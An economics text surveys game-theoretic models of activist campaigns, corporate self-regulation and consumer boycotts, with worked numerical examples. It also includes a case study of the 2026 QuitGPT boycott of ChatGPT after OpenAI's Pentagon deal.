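A single victory can set off the same process. Baron and Diermeier expect a domino effect, in which competitors adopt the activist's demands to avoid being the next target. RAN asks more of each successive target, which gives those competitors a reason to act quickly. This escalation can also help the firm that concedes first. Its higher costs would otherwise put it at a disadvantage, but its rivals may eventually have to spend even more.

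Some firms are large enough to spread a standard through their contracts. Walmart has over 10,000 suppliers in China, as Abito and colleagues point out, so a new condition in its purchasing contracts can reach thousands of factories that no activist has ever approached.

Firms caught in a race can avoid it by agreeing on how much each will improve. In the two-firm example, a code requiring an improvement of 0.125 from each firm would be worth 0.25 to the activist, as much as a campaign, and would cost each firm a quarter of what the race costs. An activist who thinks it can start a race will hold out for more. A common code can therefore improve on existing practice while letting the industry do less than its members would have done separately.

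An industry that already has a trade association can easily organise a code, as American forestry companies did. Citigroup and three other banks developed the Equator Principles, a common set of guidelines for financing projects in ecologically sensitive areas, while RAN was campaigning against Citigroup. For Citigroup the code was a defence against that campaign, but for banks that RAN had not yet reached it was closer to preemption.

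RAN kept pressuring banks after they launched the principles in 2003. Citigroup still had to come to terms with RAN in 2004, and RAN then turned to Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase. The hold-up problem would lead us to expect this when firms write the code and the activist has promised nothing in return.

### Keeping citizens from lobbying for a law

Firms may also change their practices to head off legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as deterring a group of citizens from entering politics. The firms first choose how far to regulate themselves. The citizens then decide whether to pay the cost of organising, and if they do, both sides compete to influence the law.

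Suppose a law would cut pollution by 10 units, each worth $1 million to the citizens, and organising to get it passed would cost them $6 million. If the firms do nothing, the citizens organise and gain a net $4 million. If the firms voluntarily cut 4 units, a law would add only 6 more, worth $6 million. That is no more than the cost of organising, so the citizens don't organise. They gain $4 million either way, but the firms cut 4 units instead of 10. If organising cost $9 million, the firms could prevent it by cutting a single unit.

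A company usually keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less profitable, whereas the firms here deter citizens by making them better off. This works without promises from anyone, because each voluntary cut in pollution leaves less for a law to achieve. Maxwell and colleagues show that such self-regulation can benefit both sides once the costs of political influence are counted. In the example, though, pollution falls by less than half as much as it would have under the law, so anyone who is harmed by the pollution but was not part of the citizens' calculation is worse off than with the law.

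Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory using data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely stricter regulation was, and found that firms reduced their releases more where membership was higher. The result fits the theory, but it also fits several others. People who join conservation groups may boycott polluters or protest outside their plants, and Baron and Diermeier cite the same finding in support of their own model, in which the threat comes from activists rather than the law. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, suggests that pollution may be a symptom of wasteful production, so that firms save money by cutting it. This could explain why releases fell, but it less easily explains why they fell most where conservation groups had the most members.

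Experiments can separate these explanations more cleanly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry took part. The experiments measured opinions rather than decisions about whether to lobby, but the results support the step in the theory that the data on toxic releases could not isolate. They also give firms another reason to adopt a code together, since a company acting alone gets less protection from stricter regulation.

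However, officials do not always reward good behavior. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that regulators can choose how strictly to enforce existing rules, and may demand more from a firm that has shown it is willing to go green. That firm then faces the hold-up problem again, this time with the regulator instead of the activist.

### When a firm wants its rivals regulated

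Firms sometimes want regulation. Lyon observes that the spread of voluntary programs seems puzzling given the familiar strategy of using government to raise rivals' costs. In 2013, Lyon and Stephen Salant connected the two in a model where activists force some firms to change, and those firms then lobby for a rule that binds their competitors.

A numerical example illustrates the change of sides. Suppose two identical firms each decide how much to produce, and the price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every unit they produce between them. If each unit costs $40 to make, each firm earns a profit of $400. A cleaner process would raise the cost to $46 a unit.

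| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses the cleaner process | $400 | $400 |
| Only the first firm uses it | $256 | $484 |
| A law requires both to use it | $324 | $324 |

At the start, both firms oppose the law because it would cost each of them $76. After an activist has forced the first firm to switch, that firm would gain $68 from the law and has reason to lobby for it. Gaining this ally may help the activist more than the concession itself. Citigroup's chief executive could only offer to call his competitors, who could ignore a call more easily than a law.

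The second firm now has $160 to lose from the law instead of $76, so it will fight harder. But the two firms' combined stake in blocking the law falls from $152 to $92. Whether the law passes depends on how much influence each firm has and how much the activist and its supporters can add.

The idea circulated well before the model. Baron and Diermeier report that in 2001 the former Greenpeace head Paul Gilding, commenting on the boycott of ExxonMobil, said drivers would press gas stations, which would press the oil companies, which would press governments. Shell and BP Amoco had by then left the industry lobby that dismissed climate change. Leaving a lobby is a much smaller step than campaigning for a law, and it is not clear that boycotts caused either company to leave.

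## Reputations for toughness among firms and activists

A firm can also try to avoid a campaign without improving its practices, by convincing activists that the campaign would fail. Baron and Diermeier suggest that a company might build a reputation for ignoring coercion by challenging regulations, fighting lawsuits it could settle and confronting activists. For example, an oil company could support the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed strong action on global warming, or Arctic Power, which wanted to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling. BP left both groups, and activists could reasonably take that as a sign of softness.

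### Soft firms that bluff

In the earlier example of signaling, half the firms were hard, with a 0.2 chance of conceding, half were soft, with a 0.8 chance, and half the soft firms paid to look hard. With every cost and benefit parameter again set to 1, the formulas for the best campaign give these figures:

| What the activist knows | Estimated chance of concession | Demand | Threatened harm | Expected gain |
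|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the industry average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The firm acted tough | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The firm did not act tough | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |

A firm suffers the threatened harm whether or not it concedes, so a bluff saves a soft firm 1.67. If bluffing costs exactly that much, soft firms are indifferent, and half of them may bluff. Each additional bluffer makes acting tough less convincing. Every soft firm bluffs if a bluff costs less than 1.5, and none does if it costs more than about 1.88.

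Baron and Diermeier write in their 2005 draft that the campaign after a tough signal is more aggressive than one based on the activist's original estimate of how likely the firm is to concede. A reader's notes on their 2006 draft repeat the statement. But Baron and Diermeier's formulas imply the reverse, because a tough signal lowers that estimate, and a lower estimate leads to a smaller demand and a smaller threat. The statement would be correct if the comparison were with a campaign against a firm known to be hard, which would face a harm of only 0.125.

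When firms can signal toughness, hard firms lose 0.33 instead of 0.5. Soft firms lose 2 instead of 0.5, whether or not they bluff. They would prefer that no firm could signal, but once hard firms do, a soft firm that doesn't signal reveals that it is soft.

Activism can therefore harm the activist's own cause. In the example, a quarter of all firms oppose regulations or fight lawsuits only because activists are watching. The activist may still benefit, because it can now identify some of the soft firms. Its average gain per campaign rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and the bluffs outweigh this improvement only if each does more than 0.5 of damage to the cause. But if bluffing is so cheap that every soft firm does it, the activist learns nothing and the bluffs still damage the cause.

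Acting tough can also backfire on the firm. *Radical Activism and Self-regulation* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2022) models activists who use nonviolent civil disobedience, such as blockades, and can disrupt only a few of the firms they threaten. Firms compete by offering concessions, each hoping the activists will target a rival instead. Prosecuting protesters can deter them, but it can also win them public sympathy. In the model, a firm known for prosecuting becomes a more attractive target than its rivals, so each firm would rather leave prosecution to others. A tough reputation protects a firm less well against activists who benefit from the confrontation itself than against those who need a concession.

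### Whether conceding invites another campaign

In Baron and Diermeier's basic model, only responsive firms concede, so an activist that wins once knows it can win again with a large enough threat. With a budget of 1, it could threaten a harm of 1 the next time. A refusal convinces the activist that the firm is recalcitrant and not worth another campaign.

A responsive firm that expects a second campaign therefore has reason to refuse the first. At even odds, the activist would normally demand 1, which leaves the firm indifferent between conceding and refusing. If there is also an even chance of a second campaign, conceding lowers the firm's expected payoff by an extra 0.5. To win the concession of 1, the activist then has to double the threatened harm from 0.5 to 1. Most firms are unlikely to face a second campaign, so this incentive to refuse matters little for them. Baron and Diermeier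 suggest that tobacco and alcohol companies, which face a lot of activism, may benefit from a reputation for toughness.

There is little direct evidence that concessions attract campaigns. RAN chose Ford partly because its chairman's environmental pledges suggested that he might go further, but he had not made those pledges in response to a demand from RAN. McDonald's gave in to demands for the humane treatment of farm animals. Abito and colleagues report that over the years it also changed its practices on labor conditions, antibiotics and obesity, partly in response to campaigns and partly in anticipation of them. This history fits the theory, but such a famous chain would probably have faced many campaigns however it responded to the first.

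A better test would take equally prominent firms that faced similar campaigns and compare how many later campaigns targeted the firms that conceded with how many targeted those that held out. Even that comparison could mislead, because activists may have had other reasons to think the firms that conceded were soft.

### Activists who keep their word

An activist also needs firms to believe its threats and promises. Baron and Diermeier model this as a repeated game in which one activist faces a different target in each round. The activist has to punish firms that refuse its demands and reward firms that concede. It also has to spare firms that have already done enough on their own, since otherwise the hold-up problem returns.

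Suppose that later firms stop believing an activist that breaks its word even once, so that it never wins another concession. Let *d* be the chance, after each campaign, that the activist will be able to run another. It then keeps its word only if

cost of keeping its word ≤ [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × expected gain from one campaign.

The fraction is the number of further campaigns the activist can expect, which is one if *d* is 0.5 and four if *d* is 0.8. With the parameters set to 1, the activist carries out its threat if *d* is at least *p*, the probability that a firm is responsive, and delivers its reward if *d* is at least 1 − *p*.

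Against soft firms, with a *p* of 0.8, the activist again loses a lot by carrying out its threat. Against hard firms, with a *p* of 0.2, it loses little by carrying out the threat, but its promise is hard to keep because the reward reduces its payoff by 0.25 and each future campaign is worth only 0.0625. In both cases the activist needs to expect at least four more campaigns.

Baron and Diermeier also observe that rewards are difficult to demonstrate. Other firms can see a protest outside a store, but they may not be able to tell whether an activist's praise helped the store. A reputation for punishing should therefore be easier to build than one for rewarding, which gives activists another reason to rely on threats.

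Activists have more to gain from a reputation for toughness than firms do, because they run many more campaigns than any one firm faces. A firm that expects to be targeted once in a decade gets little future benefit from an expensive show of resistance.

### When the number of campaigns is known

The repeated game depends on nobody knowing which campaign will be the last. Suppose everyone knows that an activist will run exactly 30 campaigns, each against a different retailer. If the last retailer refuses, the activist has no reason to punish it because it has no reputation left to protect, so that retailer refuses. The 29th retailer knows that its own punishment would not change what the 30th does, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier retailer, back to the first.

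In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt can stop this unraveling. In the standard example, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another and can respond to each one that enters with a costly price war. If competitors think there is a small chance that the store will always fight, an ordinary store has reason to fight the early ones so that later ones remain unsure whether it always will.

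The same calculation applies to the furniture retailers. The partial switch costs each of them $20 million and protests would cost $40 million, so a retailer concedes if it thinks protests are at least 50 percent likely. The activist values the concession at $4 million and spends $3 million on protests. Suppose one activist in 1,000 is a zealot who always punishes a refusal. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a retailer concedes as long as the chance of facing a zealot is at least one half raised to the number of campaigns remaining. With ten campaigns left, that threshold is 1 in 1,024. The first 21 of the 30 retailers therefore concede, and resistance begins only when nine campaigns remain.

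Reputation building favors the side that meets many opponents in succession, which is usually the activist. But a well-known consumer brand that hears from dozens of separate groups is in the position of the incumbent in the chain-store game, and might deter later groups by defeating the first few.

The comparison with a chain store is also limited because some firms refuse activists' demands on principle, however fearsome the activist's reputation. A chain store that competitors fear may never have to fight a price war, but an activist has to keep punishing these firms if it wants responsive firms to go on conceding. The Rainforest Action Network's eight-year campaign against the Mitsubishi companies may have been partly for this purpose.

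An activist group without a track record can show that it is serious by spending money. *Strategic Activism in an Uncertain World* (Van der Made, 2019) models a group that threatens to tell consumers about a firm's harmful technology. The firm does not know how much the group cares, and the group does not know how much switching to a clean technology would cost the firm. A group that cares a great deal can give the firm an expensive report that a less committed group would not think worth the money. RAN and Greenpeace produced large reports after long investigations before campaigning against the office supplies company Staples and the clothing industry.

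Some firms still refuse, because switching would cost them more than losing customers would. Van der Made finds that refusal is more likely when consumers already suspect the product is harmful. Their suspicion has already lowered the price they will pay, so confirming it does the firm less damage.

Some evidence comes from hedge funds that buy shares in a company and then press it to change. *Activist hedge fund success* reports that companies are more likely to settle with a fund known for being confrontational. Shareholders can vote and usually want higher profits, so this evidence supports the theory only indirectly for groups like RAN.

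### Damaging a good name to keep a firm improving

In the models discussed so far, the activist hurts firms to make its threats believable. Abito and colleagues model an activist that makes no demand and has no interest in punishment for its own sake, but still gains from damaging a firm's reputation. In each of three periods, the firm can spend money on better practices, which may improve its reputation, and the activist can campaign, which may damage it. If both succeed in the same period, the effects cancel out.

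Suppose the furniture retailer's annual profit depends on its reputation as follows:

| Reputation | Annual profit | Chance of moving up that the retailer pays for in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | $60 million | 40% |
| Fair | $100 million | 20% |
| Good | $120 million | 10% |
| Excellent | $130 million | |

The profits are chosen so that each step up in reputation adds half as much profit as the one before. A 10 percent chance of moving up a step costs the retailer $0.5 million in better practices, and doubling the chance quadruples the cost. In the last period the retailer spends nothing, because a better reputation would come too late to raise its profits. In the second period it spends less the better its reputation already is.

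The activist therefore campaigns in the first period so that the retailer will enter the second with a worse reputation. Suppose the retailer starts with a fair reputation and the campaign has an even chance of damaging it. Better practices can now either raise the retailer's reputation or offset the damage. A fall to a poor reputation would reduce profits far more than a rise to a good one would increase them, so the retailer spends more on better practices, raising their chance of success from about 39 to 56 percent, ignoring any discounting of later profits. In the second period, the average chance it pays for rises from about 16 to 22 percent because the campaign has sometimes left it with a poor reputation to repair.

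*Corporate reputation and social activism* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2019) develops this model at book length. Its chapter *A Dynamic Model of Corporate Campaigns* interprets the extra spending as self-insurance against damage to the firm's reputation. The campaign is worthwhile for the activist even if no other firm is watching, so the activist doesn't need a reputation for carrying out threats. However, the firm can't negotiate an end to the campaign, because the activist never offers to stop.

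These results depend on each improvement in reputation being worth less than the last. If each improvement were worth more, firms with better reputations would spend more on their practices, and the activist would do better to help them. Abito and colleagues allow that profits might rise slowly until a firm's reputation passes some threshold, in which case activists should leave alone the firms below it. Van der Made's result also conflicts with the assumption of diminishing returns, since a firm that consumers already distrust has less to lose from further exposure.

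The evidence is suggestive. Abito and colleagues note that the activist in their model campaigns harder against firms that do less, which agrees with Lenox and Eesley's finding that environmental activists tend to target firms with higher greenhouse gas emissions, but an activist who just targeted the worst offenders would do the same. In an earlier draft, Abito and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Kotchen and Moon, which found that companies known for irresponsible conduct later did more in the name of social responsibility. The model predicts this response after a firm's reputation suffers, although pressure from employees or regulators could have the same effect.

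The three-period model exaggerates how quickly firms relax, because a reputation is worth less as the end approaches. Abito, Besanko and Diermeier (2016), in *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure*, remove the final period and find that firms with a good reputation can still relax. They also separate criticism, which wears a reputation down gradually, from confrontation, which can set off a crisis. Patient or passionate activists rely more on confrontation, and patient firms whose brands depend heavily on good citizenship are the most likely to face it.

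## Boycotts when customers can switch to a rival: Innes's model

Baron and Diermeier's activist chooses how much harm to threaten and then pays for it. In a consumer boycott, the harm comes from customers who shop elsewhere, so it depends on what else they can buy, and a competitor gains the sales that the target loses. *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition*, by the economist Robert Innes (2006), adds that competitor to the model. Two firms of unequal size sell similar products, and an activist wants both to adopt a cleaner but more expensive production method.

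Everyone in Innes's model knows everyone else's costs and aims, unlike the activist in Baron and Diermeier's model. Innes asks why a boycott would ever take place when all sides can predict its outcome.

### The two retailers

The activist first asks each firm in turn to commit to the cleaner method. It then decides whether to prepare a boycott, against which firm, and how much to spend. The target can still give in. If it does, the activist calls off the boycott but may not recover all the money it spent, and the firm has to pay to repair its reputation. Finally, the firms set their prices and customers choose which to buy from.

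A boycott makes the target's product feel more expensive to its customers. Once a boycott has begun, the target gives in if

boycott penalty ≥ extra cost of cleaner production + cost of repairing its name,

with everything measured per item sold.

Suppose two furniture retailers share a market of one million items a year. At equal prices, the average customer would pay $18 more to shop at the large retailer, and this premium varies evenly across customers, from $30 below the average to $30 above it. Using wood from better-managed forests adds $9 to the cost of an item, and repairing a damaged reputation adds another $3. A full boycott, which forces the target to change, must therefore make its furniture feel $12 more expensive to customers. The activist can also run a small boycott that makes the furniture feel $3 more expensive, which is cheap but won't force the target to change.

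In Innes's formulas, each firm's profit per customer in the market is

- large firm: [30 + (18 − Δ)/3]² / 60
- small firm: [30 − (18 − Δ)/3]² / 60

where Δ is the large firm's disadvantage per item, counting both higher costs and any boycott penalty. The table gives the large retailer's profit and then the small one's, in millions of dollars.

| | Small retailer commits | Small retailer refuses |
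|---|---|---|
| **Large retailer commits** | 21.6, 9.6 | 19.3, 11.3 |
| **Large retailer refuses** | 20.4, 10.4 | 21.6, 9.6 |

When both retailers commit, they earn the same as when neither does, because both raise their prices by $9 to pass on the cost of the better wood. A retailer suffers only if it changes alone. When only the large retailer commits, the activist runs a small boycott against the small one, which offsets just $3 of the small retailer's $9 cost advantage. When only the small retailer commits, the activist launches a full boycott of the large one, which gives in and has to repair its reputation. When neither commits, the activist does nothing.

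The activist behaves this way because of how much of the market a full boycott would convert to better wood. Suppose the boycott is worth its cost only if it converts at least 57 percent. If neither retailer has committed, forcing the large one to change would convert only 53 percent, since some of its customers would leave for its cheaper rival. If the small one has already committed, forcing the large one to change converts the remaining 65 percent. If the large one has committed, only 45 percent remains to be converted, so the activist settles for a small boycott that moves about 2 percent of the market to the large retailer.

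### A short boycott of the large firm

The activist approaches the large retailer first. If the large retailer commits, the small one will refuse, because it then earns $11.3 million instead of $9.6 million. If the large retailer refuses, the small one will commit, because this triggers a boycott of its competitor and raises its own profit from $9.6 million to $10.4 million. The large retailer therefore earns $19.3 million if it commits and $20.4 million if it refuses, so it refuses. The activist launches the boycott, the large retailer gives in at once, and both retailers end up selling better wood.

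The large retailer could avoid the boycott by committing, but it prefers to be boycotted because its refusal leads its rival to commit. A damaged reputation costs it less than competing with a shop that still buys cheap wood. If repairing its reputation cost more than $6 an item, it would commit immediately, and the small retailer would face the boycott instead.

This result is sensitive to some of the model's assumptions. If the activist approached the small retailer first, that retailer would earn $9.6 million whether it agreed or refused, because the large one would copy its choice. Innes assumes that an indifferent firm refuses. If the small retailer agreed instead, as indifferent firms do in the earlier examples, both retailers would change and there would be no boycott.

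The activist must also ask each firm only once. If it could return to the large retailer after the small one had committed, the large one would commit too and escape the boycott. Expecting this, the small retailer would see no gain in committing and would refuse, so neither retailer would change.

### A lasting boycott of the small firm

Suppose the activist can recover more of its spending when it calls off a boycott, so that a full boycott costs it the equivalent of only 50 percent of the market. It would now boycott the large retailer even if neither retailer had committed, leaving the large one with $17.1 million and the small one with $13.1 million. The large retailer therefore does better by committing, whatever its rival does. The small retailer still refuses, because converting its 45 percent of the market isn't worth a full boycott to the activist.

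The activist runs a small boycott against the small retailer even though everyone knows it will never give in. The boycott is still worthwhile because each customer who moves to the large retailer buys cleaner furniture. The small retailer loses some customers but earns $1.7 million more than it would by changing. Nothing in the model ends this boycott, whereas in Egorov and Harstad's model a boycott's length depends on which side gives up first.

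The example has four possible outcomes, depending on the activist's cost. The first column gives the cost of a full boycott as the percentage of the market that the activist would consider a gain of equal value.

| Cost of a full boycott | What happens | Share of market converted |
|---|---|---|
| Above 64 | Neither retailer changes, and there is no boycott | 0% |
| 53 to 64 | The large retailer gives in after a short boycott, and both change | 100% |
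| 44 to 53 | The large retailer changes in advance, and the small one faces a lasting boycott | 57% |
| Below 44 | Both change in advance, and there is no boycott | 100% |

Cheaper boycotts therefore don't always bring more change. When the cost falls from 57 to 50, the large retailer can no longer hold out until its rival commits, and the small one keeps its old supplier. The activist is still better off, because it spends very little.

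Innes compared 109 American companies that faced boycotts between 1988 and 1995 with listed companies in general. Forty-five percent of the targets were the largest firm in their industry, against 3 percent of listed companies. Six of the boycotts ended within six months, and five of those targeted an industry leader. Leaders made up 44 percent of the targets of the 78 longer boycotts.

That difference fits the model, but six short boycotts are a very small sample. Innes notes that boycotts which end quickly often go unreported, and the press is probably most likely to notice a brief one when the target is famous. The long boycotts also fit less well than the comparison suggests, since the model predicts that the smaller firm will be the target. Innes explains this mismatch by arguing that customers may stop buying the product altogether, which would make even a hopeless boycott of a large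 firm worthwhile. His two-retailer model rules this out because it assumes that every customer buys one item from one of the two retailers.

### How close the substitute is

More customers will join a boycott if they have a good alternative. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 regular customers and earns $20 a year from each. The most each customer would give up to join a boycott ranges from $0 to $10 a year, spread evenly across customers. If shopping at the nearest alternative leaves them $8 a year worse off, 200 will leave, and the retailer will lose $4,000 a year. If a shop next door leaves them only $2 worse off, 800 will leave, and the retailer will lose $16,000. If switching to better wood costs $10,000 a year, the retailer would do it to stop the larger boycott but not the smaller one.

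If the shop next door also earns $20 from each customer, it gains what the retailer loses. If boycotters insist on a clean alternative, the shop would pay up to $16,000 a year to change its own wood. If they will shop anywhere but at the target, it gets the same customers without changing anything. In either case, the shop would like the retailer to hold out, since the customers may return once the retailer gives in. In a related model, Marco Haan finds that the threat of a boycott can raise firms' expected profits, because each firm gains more when its competitor is the target than it loses as the target.

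Innes's firms can also adjust their prices, which complicates the effect. If a boycott makes the large retailer's furniture feel $9 more expensive while both shops still sell old-forest wood, the retailer's market share falls from 60 to 55 percent and its profit falls by 16 percent. If customers cared half as much about which shop they used, its share would fall to 50 percent and its profit by 31 percent, but it would be no more willing to concede. The condition for conceding does not depend on how close a substitute the rival is, because a closer rival takes more customers both from a boycotted firm and from one that alone stops selling old-forest wood and has to raise its prices.

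Delacote (2009), in *On the sources of consumer boycotts ineffectiveness*, observed that heavy buyers can hurt the firm most but find leaving hardest, which may make them the hardest to recruit. If switching shops costs $2 an item, a customer who buys one item a year gives up $2, while a hotel that buys 50 gives up $100. If each would sacrifice at most $10 a year for the cause, only the customer who buys one item leaves.

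Delacote's later summary, *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts* (2011), adds that people with strong environmental views may buy less of the product to begin with. Delacote's example is tropical timber, where boycotters live mainly in rich countries but only about 20 percent of the timber logged is exported. Delacote also expects boycotts to work better in competitive markets, where customers have more alternatives. But Innes points out that an industry of many small firms may contain none large enough to be worth a boycott.

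### What boycotts do to sales

The 2011 Israeli boycott of cottage cheese, a staple food, offers unusually detailed evidence. The price had risen 43 percent since the government stopped controlling it in 2006, to about 7 shekels a tub. On June 14 a Facebook page called on people to stop buying cottage cheese until the price fell to 5 shekels, and more than 105,000 users had joined by the end of the month. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017), in *Consumers' activism*, studied daily sales in 1,127 stores from January 2010 to April 2012.

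The average price fell 24 percent in two days, to about 5.50 shekels. Sales dropped only slightly at first, but the boycott's effect was much larger, because a price cut of this size would normally have attracted many more buyers. Hendel and colleagues estimated from purchases before the boycott that, at the new price, initial sales would have been 30 percent higher without it. The gap closed after about six weeks.

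Customers had no clean rival to turn to, because three dairies made all the cottage cheese and high tariffs kept out imports. The boycott still made customers more willing to switch among the three. A 10 percent price rise by one dairy raised a competitor's sales by about 2 percent on average before the boycott and about 10 percent afterwards. Hendel and colleagues calculate that this greater sensitivity to price would justify a price cut of 8 percent for one brand, 5 percent for another and none for the third. They suggest that the dairies cut prices by more than this because they feared new price controls, lawsuits or damage to their brands.

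The largest dairy, Tnuva, behaved somewhat like Innes's large firm. Its chairperson said on television that it would not cut prices unilaterally. Three new Facebook groups then called for a boycott of all its products. Tnuva lowered its wholesale price, and the other two dairies followed. But these dairies had an easier concession to make than the firms in the model, because a price cut attracts customers, whereas cleaner production raises costs.

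A boycott can also bring in new customers. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American maker of Latin food, praised President Trump, which led to calls for a boycott and a smaller "buycott" campaign urging people to buy more. Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22 percent, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that the study tracked 33,486 households that had bought Goya products in 2019 or 2020, and accounted for price changes, seasons and the pandemic.

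Goya's sales rose 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. Latino customers, the core of Goya's business, did not significantly reduce their purchases. SciTechDaily reports a modest boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties that lasted up to eight weeks. Anna Tuchman, one of the researchers, points out that some Goya products, such as its Adobo seasoning, have no equivalent. Only the 7 percent of American households that bought the brand regularly could take part in a boycott, while anyone could join the buycott.

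News coverage gave almost no hint of this result. More than 1,500 articles had Goya in the headline, but only 18 mentioned the buycott. Innes's model leaves out customers who buy from a firm to support it, because it assumes that a boycott makes the target less attractive to every customer.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to stop using the chatbot ChatGPT, began in early February 2026. The News International's *ChatGPT or 'QuitGPT'?* (2026) reports that the campaign objected to political donations by Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants.

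At the end of the month, the campaigners gained a larger grievance. Anthropic, which makes the competing chatbot Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed "all lawful uses".

*OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash*, in The Hans India, reports that QuitGPT's website suggested close substitutes for ChatGPT, namely Claude, Google's Gemini and several open-source services. But the campaign also urged people to leave Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, according to *Нейросеть попала под отмену* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Equal boycotts of both firms cancel out in Innes's model, and boycotting Google similarly makes Gemini an awkward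 alternative to ChatGPT.

QuitGPT's demands also differ from those in the model. According to its website, the campaign aimed to "make an example of ChatGPT" so that other chief executives would think twice about working with Trump. In the passages that The Hans India quotes, the campaign tells users to leave but offers OpenAI no terms for their return. A firm in Innes's model gives in so that the activist will call off the boycott, and OpenAI had less reason to give in if the boycott would continue anyway.

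The campaign's figures are hard to interpret, and no independent count supports them. In early March it claimed 2.5 million participants, but according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this total combined people who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Kommersant later reported that the organisers claimed more than 4 million. In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported a claim of 700,000 pledges to cancel. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March, so even 2.5 million departures would have been less than 0.3% of them.

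App data gives better evidence of a reaction. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in one day, roughly quadrupling, on Saturday, February 28, just after the Pentagon deal became public. Without the usual number of uninstalls, we can't tell how many people left. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13 percent that day and another 5 percent on Sunday. Downloads of Claude in the United States rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, and Claude became the most popular free iPhone app.

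The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the same Saturday. SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* attributes the uninstalls partly to opposition to the war. The two causes are hard to separate because people angry about the war had a new reason to object to a military contractor. But Claude downloads had already risen on Friday, before the attack.

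OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded quickly. On March 2 he wrote that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and said that OpenAI would add protections against surveillance to the contract. This resembles the rapid concession in Innes's short boycott, but Altman promised to amend the agreement, not to give it up. Many people who had no part in the boycott also criticized him, so the timing alone can't show that lost customers changed his mind. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3, and QuitGPT was still active in June, when Caswell (2026) described it as youth-led in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

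Anthropic gained customers from its larger rival, as the small firm does in the model when it commits first. But it had refused the Pentagon's terms before it could know how many people would switch to Claude, and it lost government business as a result. The Pentagon was also a large customer that wanted the opposite of what the boycotters wanted. In Innes's model, firms that change their practices lose customers only through higher prices, whereas an AI company that satisfies its critics may lose a government contract.

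OpenAI's later user numbers show no mass departure. ChatGPT had passed 1 billion monthly active users by June, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). But its share of the AI assistant market had fallen from more than 50 percent at the start of the year to 46.4 percent on May 31, according to Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* (2026). ChatGPT can gain users while losing share if its competitors grow faster, and some of the competitors' growth may have come from boycotters.

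Neither figure separates paying customers from free users. OpenAI would lose $168 million a year if 700,000 people each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, but far less if the same number of free users left. Customers can also use Claude without giving up ChatGPT, whereas each customer in Innes's model buys from only one firm, so a surge in Claude downloads may overstate how many people joined the boycott.

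## Boycott as a war of attrition, with and without a regulator: Egorov and Harstad's model

The lasting boycott in Innes's model never ends, but real boycotts do. Shell gave in to Greenpeace after two months in 1995, while RAN needed about four years to win concessions from Citigroup. Egorov and Harstad model a boycott as a war of attrition to study how long it lasts and who wins. They also add a regulator who can legally require the change the activist wants.

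Most of the earlier models fix the order of moves. Here the firm, the activist and the regulator can each act at any moment, or never. The firm can self-regulate but cannot reverse that decision. The activist can start a boycott and call it off. Nobody can commit in advance, so an activist cannot bind itself to a five-year boycott, even if a credible threat of one would help it.

### Who gives up first

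In the 2017 version of the model, a boycott costs both sides more the longer it lasts. Each side learns how well it can bear these costs only after the boycott starts, and never learns how well its opponent can bear them.

Suppose that after t years the boycott costs the firm a yearly rate of t divided by its staying power. At any moment, a firm with a staying power of 2 has half the costs of a firm with a staying power of 1. Staying power follows an exponential distribution with mean L<sub>F</sub>, so most firms fall below the average and a few can hold out for a very long time. The activist's staying power works the same way, with mean L<sub>A</sub>.

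If the firm gives in, it pays c a year from then on. Let d now stand for the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value. The firm's total cost of giving in is then c/d in today's money. By holding out a little longer, it postpones the yearly cost and may avoid it altogether, because the activist might quit first. If the activist quits at a rate of ρ (rho) per year, waiting is worth c + ρc/d a year to the firm. The firm holds out until the boycott costs more than that. With average staying power this takes cL<sub>F</sub>(1 + ρ/d) years, so firms give in at a yearly rate of

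φ = 1 / [cL<sub>F</sub>(1 + ρ/d)].

The activist gains b a year if the firm changes and loses l a year if it gives up, perhaps because donors lose confidence in it. Waiting postpones the loss and keeps alive the chance of winning b instead of losing l. The activist therefore quits once its own costs exceed l + φ(b + l)/d, which gives a rate of

ρ = 1 / [L<sub>A</sub>(l + φ(b + l)/d)].

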